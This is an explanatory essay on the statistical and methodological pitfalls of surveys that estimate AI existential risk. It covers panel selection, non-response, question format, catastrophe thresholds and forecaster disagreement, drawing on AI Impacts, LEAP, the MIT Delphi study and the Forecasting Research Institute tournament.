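Even a perfect census would establish only what a group believes, and the whole group may be wrong. Grace and colleagues defend surveys by arguing that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. That can be true if the errors are independent, so that high guesses offset low ones. But if most of a profession has the same blind spot, the errors all go in the same direction, and the median will be wrong however precisely it is measured.

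### People who choose the subject

People join some fields because of what they believe about the risk. Suppose 1,000 students look into a threat, and 900 conclude that it has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity while 100 conclude that the chance is 10%. Of these, 9 of the 900 and 50 of the 100 go on to work on the threat. Even a flawless survey of the resulting field would find a median of 10%, although the median among all 1,000 students was 0.1%.

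This doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. They have usually thought about the question longest, and they may be worried because of what they learned. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Studying the risks may have made them more worried, or they may have studied the risks because they were already worried. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by surveying the same students at the start of their training and again ten years later, as long as they also kept track of those who left.

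Audiences select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject, whose median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The paper gives self-selection as one likely reason for the gap, along with changes to the question, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are clearly not a sample of the public, but the same self-selection is easier to overlook in a group with professional titles.

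A survey's entry rules can screen out people who doubt the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds. Respondents needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a governance or safety organisation, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These rules are a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but they would probably exclude someone who looked into AI risk, found little in it and went back to other work.

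### People who don't reply

For an average, the error due to non-response has a simple form. If a share *r* of the people invited reply, then

error = (1 − *r*) × (mean of those who reply − mean of those who don't)

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey reply, with a mean answer of 10%, and the other 85% would have averaged 4%. The true mean for everyone invited is 4.9%, so the survey's mean is 5.1 percentage points too high. Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce this error if the response rate and the difference between the two groups' means stayed the same.

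The response rate limits how far a survey's median can be from the median for everyone asked. If 80% of people reply, the median for everyone must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers received, whatever the other 20% think. If fewer than half reply, there is no limit, because the people who didn't reply could all be above or all be below every answer received. Most surveys about existential risk have response rates below half.

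The best evidence on who does not respond comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported by Grace and colleagues. The survey reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, which is normal for a survey of that size. Grace and colleagues then drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public details about them. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as those with fewer.

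The gap in citations fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. She ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract people who have less email to answer or are more eager to be heard, so respondents are likely to be more junior.

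Being too busy to reply may have little to do with a person's opinion of the risk, but Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts questions for a reason related to his opinion. He read them and thought many were written from the perspective of people who already expect catastrophe. If researchers who doubt the risk also tend to object to the questions, they will drop out more often than others and the median estimate will rise.

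Grace and colleagues found no sign of strong participation bias, and they note that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison with non-respondents covered careers, sex and location, and public profiles rarely show what someone thinks about extinction.

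### People who won't give a number

Some people reply but refuse to name a probability. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"), the highest answers were 60–80%, from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Still others thought far too little was known to make an estimate.

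Leaving out people who refuse to give a number can move the median a long way. Suppose 15 of 50 people refuse. The median of the other 35 is the 18th of their answers, ranked from lowest to highest. If all 15 privately thought the risk was lower than anyone else did, the median for all 50 would lie between the 10th and 11th of those answers. If they all thought it was higher, it would lie between the 25th and 26th. When answers are spread over several orders of magnitude, these two medians could differ by a factor of a hundred.

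A median depends only on the order of the answers, so using one partly solves the problem of people who won't give a figure. Someone who says only that the risk is very low can still count as one answer below the median. The organiser need only ask whether the risk is above or below, say, 1%, and most people who dislike false precision can probably answer that.

Researchers who think nobody knows enough to estimate the risk are harder to account for. In the language of deep uncertainty, they deny that anyone has the right model or the right list of outcomes. Counting them as missing values treats a considered opinion as a gap in the data, as if a more persistent interviewer could have gotten a number from them. Recording them as 50% also seems wrong, since they haven't said that extinction is as likely as not. A survey can report their view most faithfully by giving the share of people who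 declined to estimate, and their reasons, next to the median estimate from the rest. This share is easily lost when others quote the result, because three professors who estimate 60–80% make a better headline than a group that says the question has no answer yet.

### Two surveys of economists

The makeup of a panel can affect its estimates even when researchers choose the members carefully. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups how likely AI was to make rapid progress by 2030, meaning it would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. An appendix compares their answers with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a separate panel that answers repeated surveys. The table gives the median probability of rapid progress, with the number of respondents in brackets.

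| Group | Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026 | LEAP, 9 February to 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (69) | 20% (54) |
| AI experts | 15% (52) | 23% (126) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (38) | 15% (55) |
| General public | 19% (401) | 20% (706) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups of economists. Half of the economists in the main survey answered between 7.3% and 20%, and half of those in LEAP answered between 10% and 30%. With spreads and panels of those sizes, two random samples from the same profession would typically differ by about 3 points. That figure is rough because people favour round numbers, but the actual gap is much larger.

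Karger and colleagues think different kinds of respondents could plausibly explain the differences, but caution that timing may also have contributed. Some answers to the main survey were four months older than any in LEAP, and AI advanced quickly that winter. The public's medians hardly differ, which is weak evidence against a general shift in opinion, though the public may also follow AI news less closely.

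Recruitment may also explain why LEAP's median was higher. LEAP had recruited leading economists of AI, while the main survey also invited specialists in growth and technology and well-known economists of any kind. If economists who expect a lot from AI are more likely to study it, LEAP's median would be higher even if both surveys had run on the same dates. The published figures can't separate this effect from timing. This uncertainty is avoidable, because asking both panels the question in the same week would be cheap and would largely separate the two.

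The two panels of economists differed by a factor of two even on a question about AI's abilities by 2030. The choice of panel could matter much more for estimates of extinction by 2100.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

A bigger panel makes a biased survey look better without making it more accurate. Suppose the median answer in a profession is 1%, and about two-thirds of its members give answers within a factor of ten of that (0.1% to 10%). Suppose also that the members willing to take surveys are more worried, with a median of 3% and the same proportional spread. The table shows typical results for an organiser who hears only from willing members.

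| People who answer | Typical 95% interval for the median | Chance that the interval contains 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.7% to 14% | About 70% |
| 140 | 1.9% to 4.8% | Less than 1% |
| 1,400 | 2.6% to 3.5% | Practically zero |

With 14 respondents, the interval is so wide that it usually contains the right answer despite the bias, whereas with 1,400 it looks authoritative but almost certainly misses. A random sample of 56 members who all replied would typically give an interval of 0.5% to 2.1%. That looks less impressive than the interval from 1,400 volunteers, but it is centred on the right figure.

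Readers can also mistake a narrow interval for agreement among respondents. When Grace and colleagues enlarged their survey from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, the interval around the average forecast of when machines would outperform humans at every task became visibly narrower. They warn that it narrowed because they had asked more people, and that the researchers' predictions had not converged.

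### Remedies

Organisers can start by defining a sampling frame, the list of people they will draw the panel from. Karger and colleagues required their economists to have a doctorate in economics or a related field, to work as economists in an OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich countries), and to have either a minimum number of citations or a post at a top-100 institution. They built their lists from publications, conference programmes and staff pages. Another team could repeat this procedure, which isn't possible when organisers ask friends to pass on an invitation.

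A sampling frame doesn't prevent nonresponse, but it lets researchers measure it. The search for AI industry staff produced up to 2,209 people to invite, of whom 27 were in the final sample. For AI policy researchers, the figures were 594 and 24. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can give a completion rate of 20% for the 826 people whose invitations its organisers tracked, but the other 109 of its 272 experts came through channels with no count of how many people were invited.

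A survey also needs to justify whom it includes in its sampling frame. Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey expanded from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023, and researchers from the original two held much the same opinions as the whole sample. This suggests that the choice among technical venues matters little. But AI Impacts still hadn't surveyed researchers who publish at the ethics conferences, so the comparison can't show whether including them would change the results.

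Better recruitment can raise the response rate. In a pilot for the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered one random group $50 and another nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered the money to everyone. They also described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views on extinction. Payment is most useful if it attracts people who have no strong feelings about the subject, since enthusiasts would have answered without it.

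The most direct check on bias is to pick some non-respondents at random and press each one for an answer, because this measures the missing opinions themselves. But people who have ignored three emails tend to ignore a fourth. Müller and Bostrom tried this after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at one of their conferences, refused to take part. Their random follow-up got three replies, too few to show whether most non-respondents agreed with him. Still, an organiser with money to survey either a thousand more volunteers or fifty reluctant non-respondents would usually learn more from the non-respondents.

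Reweighting corrects for a lopsided panel by counting some answers more than others. If women are a fifth of a profession but only a tenth of the respondents, each woman's answer gets a weight of two and each man's a little less than one. The method works only for traits the analyst can observe, and only if the people who replied resemble those with the same traits who didn't. Giving extra weight to the industry researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey won't help if their sceptical colleagues didn't reply.

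Weighting Müller and Bostrom's groups by the number invited, as in the 12% figure above, also makes the result more sensitive to chance. Each of the 26 Greek respondents then stands for nearly ten people, while each respondent from the general-intelligence conferences stands for about one and a half. One unusual answer from Greece would therefore move the result more than six similar answers from the conferences combined.

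Reporting each group separately avoids having to choose weights. Readers of Müller and Bostrom's survey can see that participants at the conferences on general intelligence gave 24% and the most-cited authors 8%, and can decide whose opinion they want. But each figure then comes from a smaller panel. The interval for the tournament's 29 AI experts already spans a factor of 20, and dividing them further, for example by employer, would soon leave groups as small as the panel of 14, with intervals too wide to compare.

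## Error from how the question is asked

A well-chosen panel can still give very different answers to two versions of the same question. The largest known example comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the 2022 tournament.

### Percentages and odds

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that supplies survey respondents, and asked them to give the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught the researchers anything they couldn't have learned from random people online.

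The researchers then surveyed the same people again, first showing them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
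|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The researchers changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They also gave the second version to people who had already answered the first, and some may have taken being asked again as a hint that their first answer was too high. An experiment with four randomly assigned groups would separate the effects of the scale and the examples. One group would answer in percentages and another in odds, and two more would do the same after seeing the examples. Recruiting people online is cheap, so this uncertainty is avoidable.

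Both changes could lower the answers. To give an answer below 1%, a respondent has to use a decimal point on a percentage scale but only has to add another zero on a "1 in X" scale. People also generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A respondent who means "possible but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% on one scale and 1 in 100,000 on the other.

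The examples probably affected the answers too, since both medians in the second version are within a factor of three of the 1 in 10 million listed for a newborn becoming president. In later work the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thinks these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

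Respondents had more information when they gave the second set of answers, but at least in this case, the examples seem to have moved them from one implausible number to another. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave a median of 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for extinction from natural causes alone. The public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together is 600 times lower.

Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement of the results, expected a smaller effect on these groups because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but a much smaller effect would still be large. If the second version lowered the AI experts' median of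 3% by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the result would be 0.003%, slightly less than the tournament's figure for natural causes.

Expertise in a related subject may not protect much against this kind of error either. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and suggested about 15%.

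### Tests on risks with known answers

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequency they know. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three such experiments. A risk ladder is a list of familiar hazards arranged by probability, much like the examples in the institute's survey. Some respondents gave their estimates as "1 in x" and others as "x in 100,000", and the scale strongly affected how high their estimates were. Showing people a ladder or a few comparison risks did not weaken this effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. It changed estimates for more common hazards less.

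These experiments suggest that the scale and the examples each influenced the institute's respondents somewhat. They can't explain a factor of 750,000 on their own, because they dealt with ordinary hazards. They also show that a list of examples doesn't remove the effect of the scale.

Examples can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. One successful guess is weak evidence, but Karger and Pavel Atanasov, a fellow forecasting researcher, have begun a large experiment of the same kind. In early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, though Karger did not know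 whether this would last.

The Forecasting Research Institute had set out its plans for this work a year earlier in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). Morris describes an old finding that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. The institute proposed to test whether good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, partly with simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probability. It also proposed asking only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

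Another approach is to magnify the range from 0 to 1% on the answer scale. Critics objected that older surveys that did this encouraged low answers. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) describes a later version that avoids the problem, in which everyone first answers on an ordinary line from 0 to 100% and only people who choose a point below 1% see the magnified range. In earlier research, this reduced the number of zeros and made the answers better predictors of people's attitudes and behaviour. An extinction survey could easily use the same method, and would probably get fewer answers of exactly zero.

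Format matters much less for some other forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* reports a test in which people predicted the results of three studies in development economics. Researchers randomly varied the reference values, the units, the range of the slider, and whether people typed a number or used a slider. These changes generally had little effect on the forecasts. The quantities were of ordinary size, so a change of format could hardly move an answer by a factor of a thousand.

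### A share of votes reported as a probability

Answers to one question can also be reported as answers to another. This happened in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month on the future of AI. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

The institute had not asked for that probability. It had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and asked what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and titotal worked out its consequences. There were three different questions in play:

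- how likely rapid progress is, which is what the report appeared to give
- how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, which is how a footnote described the question
- what share of the panel will choose "rapid", which is what respondents were actually asked

Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. Her answer to the second question should then be

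0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

She believes rapid progress is fairly unlikely, yet her honest answer is more than one and a half times her real probability. There would be a gap even if the panel didn't favour "rapid". If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her answer is still 28%.

For the third question, suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses the squared difference between forecast and result, so her best answer is the average of the two percentages, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, which is again about 36%. If it used the plain difference, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks slower progress is more likely. As titotal points out, few people are likely to work this out in the middle of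 a long survey.

The same formula shows how little the 23% reveals about a respondent's beliefs. If *a* is the share she expects to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and *b* the share when it isn't, then

probability of rapid progress = (answer − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If someone answered 23% and expected *a* to be 90% and *b* to be 20%, the probability of rapid progress would be about 4%. If she expected *a* to be 90% and *b* to be 10%, it would be 16%. If she expected the whole panel to be right, so that *a* is 100% and *b* is zero, it would be 23%.

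It is also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. The text was three and a half pages long and did not repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misread it. If some respondents gave their own probability and others predicted the vote, the published average mixes the two, and no later analysis can separate them.

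The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that nobody will be able to say objectively in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute will be able to count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. Karger added that the format can use even a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person may still predict the other panelists' votes well. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

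These are fair reasons to collect such forecasts, but not to use them as probabilities. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests first asking people for their own probability, then asking them to predict the panel's answer. The extra question would take a minute, and it would give readers both people's opinions and forecasts the institute can score.

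Bouchard also objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, that the scenarios included no option for very little progress. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected less than this by 2030 still had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and might have inferred that the organisers considered this much progress the minimum to expect. A co-author of the report replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. The institute could measure the effect by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. The co-author said that LEAP was already running tests of this general kind.

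### Scoring people against each other

LEAP's question about votes belongs to a family of methods that reward people for predicting other people's answers. Karger and colleagues proposed using these methods for existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* because the usual rewards for accuracy don't work. Few people today care about a $10 bonus payable in 2100, and nobody can collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction. A forecaster who cared only about the money would therefore answer 0% when asked about extinction, whatever she believed.

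Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers ask a forecaster to predict another group's median answer, such as that of a panel of superforecasters. They can pay her within weeks, according to how close she gets. The method relies on her expecting the other group to weigh the evidence well. If she thinks its errors are as likely to be high as low, her best prediction of its answer is her own best estimate of the risk, so she has a reason to think hard and report honestly.

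Karger described a test of the method on 1,500 members of the public, who answered short-range questions whose outcomes the researchers could later check. A third of them were not rewarded for accuracy, a third were rewarded based on the actual outcomes, and a third were rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

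The result is encouraging, but superforecasters have a record on short-range questions that gives others good reason to expect them to be right, and they have no such record on extinction. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects the experts to say 3% will earn the most by answering 3%. Her answer is then useful evidence about the experts' reputation but doesn't reveal her own estimate. Karger accepts that the choice of group is crucial. Someone paid to predict what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated subject might do best by answering 50%.

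Under reciprocal scoring, two groups that predict each other's estimates can also settle on a number for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If everyone has read that Ord puts the risk at one in six, each group may guess that the other will say something similar, and both would then earn their rewards without having learned anything about the risk.

The tournament's headline figures are less affected by this because they are beliefs that participants were not rewarded for. The organisers also found that participants who were best at predicting others' opinions gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because people with good general judgement see less danger, or because people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks. Unless the researchers can rule out the second explanation, the finding is only weak evidence that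 the lower estimates are better.

### How bad the event has to be

Surveys about "catastrophe" define the word very differently. The most informative comparisons come from panels that gave estimates for more than one definition. In the tournament, the experts' median was 20% for the death of more than 10% of people and 6% for extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The experts' median was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for the first event and six times theirs for the second, so how strongly the two groups appear to disagree depends partly on which event a writer quotes.

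LEAP's ninth survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), included a much milder "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% probability by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The same experts put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A headline about a "62% chance of AI disaster" would greatly overstate the experts' estimates if readers took "disaster" to mean the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

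*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, often called the MIT Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons before revising. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by late 2030, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation.

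| Event | Smallest number of deaths that counts | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's major harm event | 50 | $100 billion in damage |
| MIT Delphi study's catastrophic outcome | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm such as global democratic collapse |
| A threshold of 10 million deaths | 10 million (about 0.12% of humanity) | None |
| Global catastrophe in the tournament and LEAP | Roughly 800 million (10%) | None |
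| Extinction in the tournament | All but 5,000 people (99.99994%) | None |

A forecaster estimating the row for 10 million deaths can start from how often such events have happened, because history contains several. The Second World War passed that threshold, and so did Covid-19, by the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. No event in the past hundred years has killed 10% of humanity, so a forecast for that threshold depends much more on judgement.

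If meeting any one of several conditions counts as an event, the event is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In both LEAP and the MIT study, the event is either a loss of $100 billion or a number of deaths, which is 50 in LEAP and a million in the MIT study. This equates one death with $2 billion in LEAP and $100,000 in the MIT study. In the MIT study, a $100 billion loss is likely to happen long before a million deaths, so the deaths in the definition may have had little influence on the answers.

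PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a related objection from one of the MIT study's experts. The expert wrote that if AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage would exceed a million dollars, one of the lower thresholds on the scale, even if the rest of society benefited. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers losing a year's pay would amount to $100 billion in damage, and their unemployment would count as a catastrophe alongside a war that killed a million people.

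The scale also covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the scale, experts were to use the highest level of severity when several harms were possible. Adding areas to the list therefore makes a catastrophic rating more likely. Suppose a risk had a 2% chance of reaching the catastrophic level in each of the ten areas, independently. The chance of it reaching that level in at least one area would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The risk would count among those above 10%, although the chance of catastrophe in each area was only 2%.

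*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges much of this in its footnotes. The thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Small changes to the scale could also move individual risks across the 10% line. The ranking of the 24 risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because all were rated on the same scale. But it could still shift if some risks do most of their harm in areas where the threshold is easier to meet.

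The gap between the thresholds of 10% of humanity and all but 5,000 people causes a different kind of error. A commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters who answered the tournament's extinction question were imagining the loss of 99% or 99.99% of people. A loss of 99.99% would leave about 800,000 survivors, 160 times the limit for extinction. The commenter suggested asking about several thresholds in between. A forecaster who had just given 0.5% for the loss of 99% of humanity would then have to consider how much lower the probability of a larger loss should be.

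Time horizons can matter as much as thresholds. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included the human population falling by at least half along with a large drop in wellbeing. On this question, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Together, the two changes reduced the gap from a factor of 250 to a factor of 1.3, but the answers don't show how much each contributed.

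### Three rounds of AI Impacts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The number of respondents grew, but the response rate fell from 21% to 17% and then to 15%. AI has changed so much that the surveys are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what researchers think, but they remain the best large experiment on how question wording affects the answers.

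In 2023 the organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broadest was about the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and the median answer was 5%. A narrower one was about the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median answer was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, because the broader question covers every case of it. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, because a median tends to jump from one round number to the next.

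The third version asked the same question as the first, but only about the next 100 years. Its mean was 14.4%, only slightly below the 16.2% for all future time. Respondents may have thought most of the danger would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later quoted this 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", but the question also covered disempowerment, and half the respondents gave 5% or less.

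Wording had an even larger effect on the surveys' forecasts of when machines could do all human work. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation may involve more than a list of tasks, but it is hard to see how that could justify a gap of 69 years.

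Later surveys adapt the AI Impacts wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for instance, asked its Harvard audience in March 2026 about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded" AI development. The median answer after the event was 70%. The AI Impacts version let people make their own assumptions about policy, so a person who expects governments to intervene could sincerely give a low answer to that version and a high one to this question.

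### What better questions can fix

Some of these errors are easy to remove. If LEAP had asked a dozen people to read the question about votes and explain it in their own words, it would probably have discovered the confusion before the survey began. Clear definitions can prevent readers from quoting a figure for 50 deaths beside one for extinction, and separate questions for deaths and money would show which of the two a respondent had in mind. Survey software could also flag apparent contradictions as they arise. If someone gives a 1% risk of extinction from engineered and natural diseases together and 0.8% from natural ones alone, the software could ask whether they think natural diseases account for four-fifths of the danger.

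Randomising the wording is more limited because it measures the effect of the wording without showing which version is right. Suppose an organiser gives each half of a panel one of the two formats from the institute's public survey, and the medians are again 5% and 1 in 15 million. Their ordinary average is 2.5%, but their geometric mean, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 17,000, which is more than 400 times smaller. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either average. The organiser has learned that the headline estimate depends heavily on the format, which readers need to know, but she still can't say what the panel believes.

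The panel may have no definite belief about the number, and recording error is only possible if people believed something before anyone asked. Bruine de Bruin and Carman studied this problem in the Netherlands, where they asked 5,366 people for the probability of events such as dying within ten years or catching the flu. They randomly assigned respondents to type a number, click on a line from 0 to 100%, or click on a line that magnified the area around their choice. Both kinds of line reduced the number of people who answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

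Many of those 50% answers were not estimates. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman's earlier work, people who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea, or that nobody could know. A line on a screen may lead such a person to click on 37% instead, which looks more like an opinion. Bruine de Bruin and Carman checked how closely the answers related to people's health and behaviour, and found that answers given on the lines were, if anything, slightly more closely related than typed ones. But people have some experience of their own health, and researchers can't run the same check on answers about extinction.

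One of the 24 risks in the MIT study concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. The organisers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than any judgement about the risk. The organisers sensibly left this risk out of their main chart. Experts may have improvised just as much on other questions without saying so.

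How often people make up an estimate on the spot probably depends on the group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, so a large survey of the profession is likely to collect many such estimates. The tournament's participants had months to form an opinion, and few changed their minds much. Even so, the AI experts' median fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The participants also gave these estimates in one format, and a person can repeat "3%" for months and still write "1 in 10,000" when asked for odds.

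An organiser can check whether respondents hold a belief that the survey can record by asking the same people in both formats, a few weeks apart, with half starting with each. If most give roughly the same probability both times, they do hold one. If their answers change by a factor of a thousand, better wording won't reveal a true figure. Many of them could probably still say whether they think AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, or whether extinction is less likely than a death by lightning, and the organiser would do better to publish those comparisons than a percentage.

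## Disagreement between forecasters and doubt within each one

Forecasters who understand a question perfectly can still give very different answers, and each may also be unsure of their own. For a quantity such as economic growth, a formula called the law of total variance separates a panel's uncertainty into disagreement between forecasters and doubt within each one. The formula works badly for extinction because extinction is a yes-or-no event.

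### The law of total variance

Variance is the average squared distance between a quantity and its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean. Suppose each member of a panel forecasts economic growth in 2050 by giving a range of possible values and how likely each one is. Forecaster *i*'s values have mean *mᵢ* and variance *vᵢ*, and *M* is the average of all the forecasters' means. An analyst picks a forecaster at random and then draws a growth rate *Y* from her forecast. The distance from *Y* to *M* has two parts:

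*Y* − *M* = (*Y* − *mᵢ*) + (*mᵢ* − *M*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero because the forecaster's possible values average out to her own mean. Her expected squared distance from *M* is therefore *vᵢ* + (*mᵢ* − *M*)², and averaging over the whole panel gives

total variance = average of *vᵢ* + average of (*mᵢ* − *M*)²

The average of *vᵢ* measures doubt within forecasters, and the average of (*mᵢ* − *M*)² measures disagreement between them. If one forecaster expects growth of 2% and another 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point, both parts equal 1, or half of the total. If the second forecaster expected 8% instead, the disagreement would rise to 9 and make up 90% of the total.

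*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies this to the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey about AI. On many questions, the experts gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The institute fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers and pooled the distributions. Across all these questions, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts.

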